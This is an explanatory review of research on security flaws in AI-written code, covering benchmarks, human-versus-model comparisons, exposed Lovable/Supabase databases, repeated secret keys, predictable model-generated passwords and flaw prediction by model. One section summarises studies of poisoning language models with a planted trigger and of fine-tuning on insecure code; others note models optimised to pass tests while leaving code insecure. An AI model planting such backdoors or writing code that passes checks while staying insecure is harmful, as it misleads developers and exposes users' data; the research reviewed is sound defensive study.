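Most requests describe what a program should do but not what it must prevent. Wu and colleagues reran four models with one added sentence asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks with working, secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3. It rose by only about one percentage point for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first three models could evidently avoid many flaws that they otherwise wrote, much as some models can recognise package names they have invented.

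The reminder left more than half of the tasks unsolved. Success rates stayed among the lowest for information exposure, in which a program reveals data it should withhold, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to an address it should refuse. The right behaviour in these cases depends on a policy, such as which customers may see a field or which addresses are internal, and neither the request nor a general instruction to be secure contains that policy.

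### Rewards for working code

Companies train coding models partly by having them attempt programming tasks and rewarding attempts that pass the tests. If the tests for the invoice search use only ordinary names, both queries earn the full reward, so training doesn't favor the secure one. A subtler example, which Haynes takes from SusVibes, is a vulnerability in Vyper, a compiler for blockchain programs. The fix depends on the order of two lines, and if someone swaps them back, every functional test in the project still passes.

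An agent that tests its own code can still leave it insecure. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports settings from an uploaded file. It wrote 33 checks, found and fixed a bug involving corrupt files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But its code read the file with a parser setting that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary program objects, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe setting for the same task and passed.

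Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests could explain why they prevent some flaws and not others. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was working and secure, compared with 2.4% for server-side request forgery and 0.7% for information exposure. Memory errors often crash a program, so a programmer who only wants it to work has a reason to avoid them, while a page that reveals too much data still works for its users. The pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the study did not train the same model with and without rewards for security. Training to pass tests also cannot explain all of the flaws, since Copilot in 2021 had many of the same ones and had learned mainly by predicting existing code.

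All three causes affect models from every major developer, because the models learn from much of the same public code, answer the same kinds of request and train against similar tests. Separate models may therefore repeat the same flaw.

### Deliberately poisoned training data

The habits described so far are accidental, but an attacker could also plant bad examples in training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden response to a trigger phrase. The number was roughly the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more clean text. The response in their main test was gibberish, so the result does not show that so few documents could make a model write exploitable code. In *Emergent Misalignment*,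 Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it wrote insecure code in most of their coding tests. They controlled the training, whereas an outside attacker would have to get the examples past a company's data filters. None of the benchmarks above found signs of poisoning, and ordinary public code is enough to explain the flaws they measured.

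## People and models writing the same functions

Most benchmarks have no human answers to their tasks, so a high flaw rate on one does not show that models write less secure code than people. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, and had three models write each one again from its description. The models' code had more security findings than the human code in Python and Java. In C the result was mixed, and the human code had the most severe findings.

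### How the comparison worked

The human functions came from about 34,000 public GitHub repositories. Each function had a docstring, a short comment in which the programmer says what it does. The researchers gave each model the docstring and the function's signature, which lists its name and inputs, and asked it to write the rest. Two open models, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, wrote functions in all three languages. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, and the newer gpt-oss-20B for C.

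Semgrep then scanned every function with the same security rules and rated the severity of each finding. The table counts findings with either of the top two ratings as severe. Those ratings are for patterns that are risky whatever the surrounding code does. The rates per 1,000 functions are calculated from the study's counts.

| | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
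| Python: % of functions with a finding | 5.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Java: % of functions with a finding | 3.0 | 8.2 | 19.6 | 6.1 |
| C: % of functions with a finding | 8.9 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Python: findings per 1,000 functions | 90 | 140 | 140 | 120 |
| Java: findings per 1,000 functions | 53 | 134 | 346 | 96 |
| C: findings per 1,000 functions | 207 | 172 | 178 | 132 |
| Java: severe findings per 1,000 functions | 4 | 29 | 44 | 6 |
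| C: severe findings per 1,000 functions | 48 | 21 | 41 | 23 |

### Results by language

In Python, Qwen appears to match people, but their code had different kinds of findings. About half of the findings in people's code were failures to check for unusual conditions, and Semgrep gave most of these its lowest rating. Excluding this weakness class, people's code had 44 findings per 1,000 functions and the models' code had 91 to 138. Much of the difference was command injection, in which a program passes outside text to the operating system as a command. GPT-3.5 Turbo's code had 13,419 of these findings and people's had 2,243. About 7% of the Python findings in people's code were severe, and Improta and colleagues concluded that the models also had more severe findings.

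The gap was widest in Java, where Semgrep flagged almost one in five of DeepSeek-Coder's functions. About 62% of that model's findings were for writing sensitive information to logs or leaving debugging code in place. Some of these may come from the test's design, because a model that sees one isolated function cannot use the project's own logging system. But even without the logging and debugging findings, DeepSeek-Coder had about five times as many findings as people. Path traversal findings in Java also varied greatly between models, with 3,738 for DeepSeek-Coder, 2,886 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4 for Qwen, compared with 14 for people.

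In C, the code people wrote had 13,565 severe findings, more than code from DeepSeek-Coder (11,491), Qwen (6,580) or gpt-oss (5,941). Half of all findings in people's C code were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The models' code had 23% to 51% fewer buffer overflows but more race conditions, in which something changes between when a program checks it and when the program uses it. People's code had 3,089 race conditions, compared with 6,593 in DeepSeek-Coder's.

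Qwen's low rate of scanner findings in C is partly due to failed answers. About 16% of its C functions were missing or malformed, compared with 4% of people's, and a scanner finds nothing in a missing function. When only usable functions are counted, the share with a finding rises from 6.7% to 8.0% for Qwen and from 8.9% to 9.3% for people.

An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), covered only Python and Java and reported that AI-generated code contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. The C results show that this does not hold for every language. The change of OpenAI model may explain part of the difference, because gpt-oss produced fewer vulnerable functions than GPT-3.5 Turbo when the researchers tested both on 1,000 Python and 1,000 Java functions. But DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen did not change, and they also did better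 compared with people in C than in the other languages.

### Findings per function and per line

The generated functions were about half as long as the human ones. They averaged 6.6 lines in Python, 7.8 in Java and 11.4 in C, while people's averaged 12.8, 14.1 and 26.4. This matters because a rate per function and a rate per line can rank the same two authors differently, as they do for people and gpt-oss in C:

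| | Findings | Functions | Findings per function | Lines per function | Findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58,061 | 280,518 | 0.207 | 26.4 | 7.8 |
| gpt-oss | 48,222 | 280,518 | 0.172 | 14.5 | 11.8 |

People have 20% more findings per function, and gpt-oss has about 50% more per line.

The models' advantage on severe findings in C also mostly disappears when findings are counted per line. Human-written code had about 1.8 severe findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.5 for gpt-oss, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek-Coder. In Python and Java, the models did worse than people by either measure, with between 2.4 and 12 times as many findings per line.

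A project needs a function to do a certain job, whatever its length, so the rate per function is the natural measure if both versions do the same job. Improta and colleagues did not test whether the generated functions worked, and they suspect that the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks, so the two versions may not do the same job. One sign of this is that a code checker found 87,606 inputs that were accepted but never used in DeepSeek-Coder's C functions, and 17,435 in people's. If someone later adds the missing behaviour, the function will grow and may acquire new flaws.

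The rate per function therefore makes a model that leaves work undone look better than it is, while a model that does the whole job concisely looks worse when measured per line. gpt-oss left 22,567 inputs unused, which was much closer to the figure for human-written code, so its functions may be short mainly because they are concise.

### Other differences between the two groups

The human-written Python and Java functions came from popular repositories, where programmers may have reviewed and repaired them for years. The models' versions were uncorrected first drafts. This difference probably favours people, although maintenance also adds features, and the extra code can contain flaws. Comparing first drafts by both would be fairer, but repositories rarely preserve a programmer's first attempt.

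The models also had less information about the task than the original programmer, who could see the rest of the project, including which inputs other code had already checked. Descriptions averaged about 25 words in Python and Java and 39 in C. Pearce and colleagues found that Copilot's suggestions followed secure or insecure examples in the same file, so a coding agent with access to the whole repository might do better or worse than the models did here.

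Static analysis adds further uncertainty because scanners raise false alarms. Improta and colleagues argue that these affect every author equally, so comparisons within a language hold even if the absolute counts are too high. They acknowledge that this is true only if the scanner misjudges each author's style equally often. They inspected a random selection of findings and saw no systematic errors, but did not estimate how many were false. Scanners also tend to overlook missing checks, which would make incomplete code look cleaner than it is.

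Another possible bias would make the models look more like people. All the human code was public, so the models may have trained on some of the original functions and reproduced them.

None of these problems easily explains the large differences in Java. In C, the share of functions with a finding differed between models and people by at most about two percentage points, and any of the problems could reverse that difference.

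### Claude Opus 4.8 on difficult tasks

All the models in the main comparison are old by late 2026. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the most troublesome tasks. They drew these from 27,346 tasks on which at least two of the older models had three or more findings each, including a shared type of defect or weakness class.

| | People: % of tasks with a security finding | Claude Opus 4.8 | People: % with a severe finding | Claude Opus 4.8 |
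|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5 | 28.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Java | 12.5 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 40.0 | 46.5 | 15.0 | 14.0 |

Across the three languages, code written by Claude Opus 4.8 had a security finding on 30.2% of the tasks, and code written by people had one on 22.7%. The difference is statistically clear in Python, borderline in C, and possibly due to chance in Java.

The researchers deliberately chose tasks that lead to findings, so 30.2% is not a typical rate for Claude Opus 4.8. Semgrep flagged 22.7% of the functions people wrote for these tasks, compared with only 6% of those in the full dataset. The selection may also exaggerate the gap between the model and people, because the researchers picked tasks on which models had done badly. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated a shared weakness on almost half of the tasks chosen because models had shared one. Tasks on which people had done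 badly might have favoured the model.

Claude Opus 4.8's Python functions were 99% as long as people's, so length does not explain the Python result. Its functions were 95% as long in Java and 79% as long in C.

### AI-written code in real projects

Developers choose, edit and test generated code before they commit it, so the code in real projects may be better than a model's first answer. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared committed AI-generated code with human-written code in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for comments crediting an AI tool, then worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They matched each piece with code of similar length in the same language, written in the same repository before the project's first known use of AI.

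CodeQL raised 10.0 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.6 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were about equal, at 0.51 and 0.52. Close to half of the alerts in both groups were for unused code, so the lower total is not good evidence that the AI-written code was more secure. Without those alerts, the rates were roughly 5.6 and 6.6.

The pattern by language was nearly the opposite of the paired study's. AI-written code had more high-risk alerts in C, and human code had more in Python and Java. The two studies used different scanners and models, and Mao and colleagues counted by line. They suggest that developers' revisions bring AI-written code closer to the code around it. But developers also decide when to use AI, and they may give it easier work. AI-assisted commits were less common in the month before a release. The paired study's main strength is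 that it compares pieces of code that do the same job, which the matching here did not ensure.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, had no human code for comparison. They found at least one weakness in 12.1% of the 7,117 AI-labelled files they could analyse. They collected the files in February 2024, and more than 90% were credited to ChatGPT. Across tools with more than a handful of files, the share with a weakness was 16% to 19% in Python, about 9% in JavaScript and 3% to 7% in TypeScript.

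These percentages cannot be compared with the paired study's 3% to 20% of functions, because a file can contain many functions and the scanners differed. It is also unclear how much of the flagged code a model wrote, because Schreiber and Tippe counted everything after the comment that mentioned the tool, and the first weakness was typically 43 lines below that comment.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied more recent tools in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They identified 302,579 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin in 6,299 repositories from the labels these tools leave in a project's history. They scanned the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files before and after each commit to separate new findings from old ones. Only 5,142 commits (1.7%) introduced security findings, 22,687 in total.

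Security findings can also be counted per commit, though commits vary greatly in size. Claude introduced about 0.10 findings per commit and Devin 0.04, but this does not show that Claude writes less secure code, since people may use the two tools for different work.

The commits introduced about one and a half times as many security findings as they removed. Human commits might do the same, because a growing program gives a scanner more to flag. Liu and colleagues did not compare the two groups because they could not be sure that unlabelled commits contained no AI-generated code.

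Of the findings the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. Most of these findings concerned poor style or maintainability, so the figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities survived. Many of the security findings may be harmless. About 38% came from one rule about how a program builds file paths, and the code it flags is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the path. Two of the researchers checked a sample of findings of all kinds and judged about 86% to be real.

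### Experiments with programmers

An experiment can randomly assign programmers to work with or without AI, which removes the problem of developers choosing when to use it. Two early experiments, published in 2023, are often cited as contradicting each other.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 were the control group. Both groups could search the web. Those with the assistant gave insecure answers more often on four of the five tasks and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Most participants were undergraduates, and the control group was small.

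Sandoval and colleagues tested a weaker Codex model on C functions. Perry and colleagues call the result inconclusive, while Schreiber and Tippe say that participants with AI help wrote more secure code. Programming language may explain part of the disagreement with Perry and colleagues, whose results were mixed on their only C task. Both experiments are mainly of historical interest because the models they used are now several generations old.

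In a newer experiment, 44 professional developers each worked both with and without GitHub Copilot. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports that Copilot helped them write working code, especially on harder tasks, but that nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. The developers knew the researchers would assess security, yet few considered it when using Copilot. Since there were no fully secure solutions in either condition, counting them cannot show whether Copilot made the code more or less secure.

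### Average flaw rates

The evidence does not support a single ratio between the flaw rates of generated and human code. In Python and Java, unedited code from older models probably has more security flaws than the human code it would replace, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the model. In C, the ranking depends on whether one counts functions or lines. The one large field comparison with human code found little difference in high-risk alerts, so developers may remove much of the gap by selecting and editing generated code. The only direct comparison here for current models covers Claude Opus 4.8 on deliberately difficult tasks.

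These results concern only the flaw rate, p in the variance formula. None of the comparisons measures r, the correlation between projects.

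## Deployed applications with the same flaw

In March 2025, two employees of Replit, which makes AI programming tools, scanned 1,645 applications built with Lovable, a competing service. They found 170 with missing or inadequate access rules on their databases. The applications belonged to different owners, but one script could find the flaw in all of them. Scans in 2026 found similar exposures in thousands more live applications.

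Many applications can share a flaw because a model repeatedly writes it for different people, or because a platform's default setting applies to every project unless someone changes it. Switching models may stop the repeated code, but it doesn't change the platform's default.

### Access rules in the database

Lovable, a Swedish company, uses AI models to turn plain-language descriptions into working websites. In 2025 it offered customers an easy connection to Supabase, a company that hosts databases, instead of building databases itself.

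In a traditional web application, the browser asks the application's server for information, and the server decides what the visitor may see. In the applications Lovable generated, the browser queried the database directly, using a key that anyone could find in the page's code. Supabase intends that key to be public. The data is protected by row-level security, a set of rules inside the database that determine who may read or change each row of a table. For the invoice example, the rules might look like this:

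```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "Customers read their own invoices"
ON invoices FOR SELECT TO authenticated
USING (auth.uid() = customer_id);
```

The first command blocks all access to invoices through the public key unless a rule allows it. The second lets logged-in customers read the rows that carry their own identifier. Without these commands, a stranger may be able to retrieve every invoice from the database. The website can still look correct, because its own pages request only the current customer's rows.

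In *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025), Alex Stamos, the security chief of SentinelOne, said that this design, which lets users connect directly to a database, can be safe, but that the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low.

### The 2025 scan

*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a flaw first found in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Anyone could read the email addresses of its roughly 500 users. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that visited the homepage of every project in Lovable's public showcase and checked whether the database would return more data than the page had requested. They found 303 inadequately protected endpoints in 170 projects, or 10.3% of the projects checked.

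The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for paid services. Another engineer, who found the flaw independently in April, reported seeing people's debts and home addresses. Strangers could also change some of the data. In May, Palmer added a record marked as paid to Linkable's database, although nobody had paid.

The count of 170 comes only from this scan. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the official US record, describes the flaw but gives no count, and Albergotti took the number from Palmer's report. Albergotti also writes that all 170 projects exposed information about users, but Palmer counted projects with inadequate rules, some of which may have exposed only harmless data. The script probably missed other exposed tables, because it checked only homepages and never logged in. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of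 projects exposed for 48 days* says that about 70% of Lovable applications had row-level security turned off, but it gives no source, and the figure does not appear in Palmer's account.

This is a clear case of correlated insecurity, since one method worked on all of these projects. GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) includes the US cybersecurity agency CISA's assessment that attackers could automate the exploit. But the scan measured only the flaw rate on one platform, and estimating the correlation r would also require the rate among similar applications made in other ways.

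### Lovable's response

According to Palmer, Lovable first denied on social media that Linkable had a problem. Palmer emailed the company about the wider scan on 21 March 2025, and it confirmed receipt three days later but did not reply further. On 24 April it released a security scan for its customers' projects. This scan checked whether a table had access rules but not whether they were correct, so a rule that let everyone read everything would pass.

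When the flaw became public on 29 May, Lovable said its security was not yet where it wanted it to be and that it would keep improving. It disputes the official record because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. But Albergotti points out that in April the company had told customers that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". Customers who believed this had little reason to check their database settings.

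### Where the missing rules came from

Supabase turned on row-level security automatically for tables created in its dashboard, but not for tables created with SQL, as Palmer explains in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). Models usually create tables by writing SQL, so those tables lacked row-level security unless the model also enabled it.

The rules were probably missing because the platform left such tables open by default and the model did not reliably close them. Lovable's instructions to the model may also have contributed, but nobody appears to have published a test that changes only the model. The default is a less likely explanation for rules that were too permissive, because even with row-level security on, someone still has to write the rule that determines which customer may see which row.

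Programmers made this kind of mistake before AI app builders became popular. *18th March 2024* (Willison, 2024) describes a scan of applications that used Firebase, a Google service that also lets browsers query a database directly. The scan found more than 124 million unprotected records in about 900 applications, and only 24% of the owners the researchers contacted fixed the problem.

A human-made template with no access rules would have spread the flaw to at least as large a share of its users, since every copy would start without those rules. Lovable's projects varied more, and the scan found no problem in about 90% of them. But turning a template into a working application normally takes some programming knowledge, whereas Lovable let people with none publish applications that collected personal data.

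### Exposed databases in 2026

Two larger scans in 2026 show that the problem continued after the 2025 disclosure. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports an analysis of Lovable projects by the German security company Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt. Loupia's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (2026) reports a scan by the security company UpGuard.

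| Scan | Applications checked | Applications or databases found | What the scan counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase | 170 (10%) | Inadequate access rules |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites that use Supabase | 16,326 (5%) | Databases with tables that anyone could read |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | 7,403 (21%) | Pages that sent email addresses without a login |

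Each scan counted something different, so these percentages do not show a trend. Crissy Field found that 24,664 projects, or 71%, sent some database entries to visitors who had not logged in, but this is normal for a page such as a shop's product list. Even the 7,403 projects that sent email addresses include some that showed only public contact details or test data. Crissy Field, which sells security reviews, also says its sample does not represent all Lovable applications.

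Some of the exposed data was clearly private, including more than 1,000 records with passport numbers. Crissy Field attributes the exposures to access-control mistakes that recur across projects, but has not published what the mistakes are, to avoid giving attackers instructions. Lovable called the problem industry-wide. It now scans projects automatically when customers publish them, and offers a more thorough scan that customers must start themselves.

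UpGuard's results give some support to Lovable's reply. Its researchers selected websites that used Supabase, whether people or AI had written the code. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, UpGuard asked each site's database for a table called "users", so it would have missed private data stored only in tables with other names. Of the databases it could read, 9,104 contained personal data. Loupia reports that UpGuard blames applications built by coding agents, but a sample of Supabase sites is better evidence about Supabase than about models. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) found at least one critical flaw of some kind in 173 Supabase applications made with Lovable and four other AI tools.

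On 30 October 2026, Supabase stopped making new tables available to browsers by default, but existing tables kept their access. This change could help separate the two causes. If new projects built with the same models expose much less data, the old default was a large part of the problem. The exposures will continue if models routinely write the extra command that opens the tables.

### Faults in the app builders

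Some exposures came from the default settings of the tools used to build the applications, not from the generated code. In May 2026, the security company Red Access reported 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) explains that some of these tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. An application published with that setting would be exposed even if a perfect model had written its code or it came from a human-made template.

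Reports differ on how many of these applications leaked private data. Axios puts the number with sensitive corporate data at about 5,000. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says more than 5,000 had essentially no access controls and close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data.

In another case, the flaw was in Lovable's own systems. The Next Web reports that anyone with a free account could read the source code and database credentials of other customers' public projects created before November 2025. A researcher reported the flaw to the company on 3 March 2026. Lovable protected new projects but left existing ones exposed, and the flaw was still open 48 days later. The company first described the exposure as intentional, then blamed its documentation and its bug bounty partner, and finally issued a partial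 apology.

The platform caused this leak, but the generated code made it worse in at least one project. The source code of a Danish nonprofit's application contained database credentials that gave access to real people's records. Both models and programmers make the mistake of writing credentials into source code.

Some flaws in Lovable applications are not shared. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in one education application, including a reversed login check that blocked logged-in users and admitted visitors who had not logged in. An attacker who found this error could not assume that another application had it.

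### Repeated secret keys

Applications generated without an app builder give a clearer example of a flaw that models themselves repeat. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) reports on 20,656 web applications that a researcher at the security company generated with models that included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts asked for production-ready applications and varied widely in subject and technology, but many of the applications contained the same supposedly secret keys and passwords. Each model tended to repeat particular values, and one value, which several models used, appeared in 1,182 applications, or nearly 6%.

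Many web applications use a secret key to recognise people who have logged in. After checking a password, the server gives the browser a token, which contains a short text stating who the user is and what they may do. The server also adds a signature, which it calculates from the text and the key:

signature = f(text, key)

When the browser sends the token back, the server repeats the calculation and accepts the text if the signatures match. The method f is public and the user can read the text, so only the secrecy of the key prevents forgery. Anyone who knows the key can write a text that names them as an administrator and calculate a valid signature for it. The server cannot distinguish this token from one it issued, so it accepts the token without requiring a password.

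Invicti demonstrated such a forgery on a restaurant ordering application that GPT-5 had written. The application checked its inputs properly and used parameterised queries, so it avoided SQL injection, but anyone who guessed its key could manage the orders and the menu. An attacker with a short list of common keys could try them on many unrelated applications with little effort.

Invicti's figure of 1,182 counts the value wherever it appeared, not only where it signed tokens, so it does not show how many applications had forgeable logins. The test applications also had no real owners who might have replaced the key before launch. Invicti warns against relying on scanner totals. Its researcher manually checked a few dozen of the most serious static analysis alerts and found only a handful were real.

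Invicti says the models learned these values from human-written code. A template with a fixed key would spread that key even more consistently, because every copy would contain it. But a template can also include a command that generates a random key for each new project, as the Python web framework Django does. A model that writes the key itself will tend to produce a predictable one.

### Predictable passwords

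Passwords generated by models have the same flaw, even when they look random. *Vibe Password Generation*, published by the security company Irregular in early 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave only 30 different passwords when asked for one in 50 separate conversations, and one of them came up 18 times. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of answers, 156 are identical, so two people who made this request would have had about a 13% chance of getting the same password.

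Security specialists measure a password's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. A random password of 16 characters, each chosen from 70, has 16 × log₂(70), or about 98 bits. Irregular used the frequency of each character at each position to estimate that Claude's passwords had about 27 bits. Even that estimate overstates their strength, because an attacker who tried the most common password first would have been right 36% of the time, even if the number of login attempts were limited.

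GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave more varied passwords, but these also followed strong patterns. For example, nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with the same letter. Because the patterns differ between models, an attacker would need a separate list of likely passwords for each one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, helped little. At the highest temperature Anthropic allows, Claude's most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts.

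A coding agent can avoid the problem by running a proper random generator, but Irregular found that small changes in the prompt's wording affected whether it did. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually used a generator when asked to "generate" a password, but not when asked to "suggest" one. Agents also chose passwords while setting up databases, so a developer might not know that a model had written one. Irregular searched GitHub for fragments typical of Claude and Gemini passwords and found dozens of matches, including some in test code and setup instructions. The matches do not show that any of these passwords protects a live service.

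A human-made template with a default password would give every user the same one, which is worse than a 13% chance of a match. But the owner and anyone who reviews the code have more reason to replace an obvious default than a password from a model, which looks unique.

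## Predicting flaws from the model that wrote the code

A model that repeats secret keys and passwords may repeat other flaws too. If so, an attacker who knows which model wrote an application could guess its flaws without seeing the code. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 1,050 programs from six models. Their method, FSTab, used only the features a visitor can see, and it correctly predicted at least one scanner warning in about 70% of the applications tested. But much of the pattern was common to all six models, so switching models would probably remove only some of the predictable flaws.

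### The FSTab experiment

The six models were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Cursor's Composer and xAI's Grok. Each wrote 150 web applications of five types: online shops, internal company tools, social networks, blogs and dashboards. The researchers used 125 of each model's applications to learn which flaws it tends to repeat, and tested on the other 25, which came from different tasks. The study's remaining 150 programs were smaller applications from a second benchmark.

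The researchers scanned the code with CodeQL and Semgrep and linked each warning to a visible feature, such as login, search or file upload. For each model, they recorded which warnings recurred with each feature. They could then predict a new application's flaws from its visible features and the model that wrote it. During testing, software identified these features from the source code, which an outside attacker would not have. However, the researchers checked by hand that a visitor could have recognised the same features.

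They compared the predictions with random lists of the same length:

| Scanner | Warnings predicted per application | Applications with at least one correct prediction | With random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 4.9 | 69.4% | 10.1% |
| Semgrep | 8.0 | 72.5% | 20.3% |

An appendix to the study puts random guessing at 9.4% and 20.8%, which makes no practical difference.

These hit rates probably leave out applications in which the scanner found nothing. The published confidence intervals fit samples of 98 of the 150 applications for CodeQL and 120 for Semgrep. Counting the missing applications as misses would lower the hit rates to about 45% and 58%. These lower figures may be more realistic, because an attacker can't tell in advance in which applications the scanner would find nothing.

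A list also counts as a hit if only one of its items is correct. Five independent guesses that are each right 20% of the time will include at least one correct guess 67% of the time. Predictions were most precise for Gemini 3 Pro (54.4% correct), followed by GPT-5.2 (36.2%), so most predictions were wrong for five of the six models. Results were less consistent on the second benchmark, whose applications had an average of 2.5 recognisable features, compared with 8.6 in the main test.

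### Four measures of recurrence

FSTab can work only if a model keeps making the same mistakes, so Kordonsky and colleagues also measured the repetition directly. They defined a flaw as a visible feature together with a type of warning, such as a login page with a warning about weak random numbers, and counted it at most once per program. Each measure gives the share of a model's distinct flaws that recur under certain conditions:

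- Feature recurrence takes all the programs that contain a certain feature and gives the share of that feature's flaws that appear in more than one of them.
- Rephrasing persistence compares the programs that a model wrote for five wordings of the same task, and gives the share of their flaws that appear in more than one.
- Recurrence within a type covers all the programs of one application type, such as online shops, and gives the share of their flaws that appear in more than one.
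- Transfer between types starts from the flaws in one application type and gives the share that also appear in any of the other four types.

| Model | Feature recurrence, % | Rephrasing persistence, % | Recurrence within a type, % | Transfer between types, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.5 | 23.2 | 33.9 | 42.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 35.4 | 21.4 | 31.8 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.2 | 25.1 | 41.4 | 58.7 |
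| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3 | 29.8 | 36.1 | 52.8 |
| Composer | 43.9 | 35.5 | 46.4 | 57.3 |
| Grok | 31.4 | 12.0 | 27.9 | 57.3 |

Rephrasing persistence was the lowest figure for every model. On average, about three quarters of the flaws found across five rewordings of a prompt appeared with only one of them. Even an unchanged prompt can give different results. Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, ran the same prompts five times on each of 20 models, at a high temperature. In 13.8% of the tests, a model's code had full protection in one run and none in another. A profile therefore describes a model's tendencies but does not reliably predict the flaws in any single application.

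For every model, transfer between types was higher than recurrence within a type, by 17 percentage points on average. Kordonsky and colleagues infer that many flaws are tendencies of the model that do not depend on the type of application. But part of the gap arises because a flaw can reappear in any of four other types when measuring transfer, but only in its own type when measuring recurrence. Suppose a flaw appears in 2% of a model's programs, whatever their type, and there are 25 programs of each type. If it appears in at least one online shop, it has a 22% chance of appearing in a second shop, but an 87% chance of appearing somewhere among the 100 programs of other types. The reworded versions of each task are naturally similar, which raises recurrence within a type somewhat, but the gap alone is still weak evidence that flaws are independent of the application type.

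Predictions are better evidence when the profiles exclude the type of application being tested. For example, profiles compiled without any online shops were used to predict the flaws in online shops. Across the six models, leaving out the target type lowered the average CodeQL hit rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

### From warnings to attacks

A hit means that a prediction matched a scanner warning, not that anyone broke into the application. In a random sample checked by hand, 82% of CodeQL's warnings and 74% of Semgrep's were genuine insecure patterns. The researchers tried attacking one generated application, a matchmaking site written by Grok. Following the predictions, they found that the site did not limit login attempts and that its search function used text matching that could take more than six seconds on a short input. A third attack was inconclusive because the site's database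 was not running. Accurate predictions shorten an attacker's search, but two applications with the same type of flaw may need different exploits.

Random guessing is a weak comparison because the random lists gave equal weight to 28 types of CodeQL warning or 39 types of Semgrep warning, although some are much more common than others. For example, the warning for missing rate limiting, meaning that a site does not restrict how often a visitor can repeat a request such as a login attempt, recurs in the CodeQL profiles of five of the six models. Flood found missing rate limiting in 98.8% of 81 tests across 27 models and tools, so an attacker could predict it without knowing the model.

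FSTab does not depend entirely on such common warnings. When Kordonsky and colleagues removed the three most frequent Semgrep warnings, FSTab still had a hit in 63.6% of applications, compared with 18.3% for random guesses. However, they did not compare it with a single list of common flaws for all models, which would be harder to beat than random guesses.

The researchers came closest to that comparison when they predicted each application's Semgrep warnings from the profile of one of the other five models, chosen at random. Coverage, the share of an application's warnings that the predictions included, was 16.4 percentage points lower than with the correct profile, or lower by a factor of 1.36, which implies a drop from about 62% to 46%. Much of the pattern therefore seems common to all six models, and an attacker who did not know which one wrote an application would still get almost three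 quarters of the coverage.

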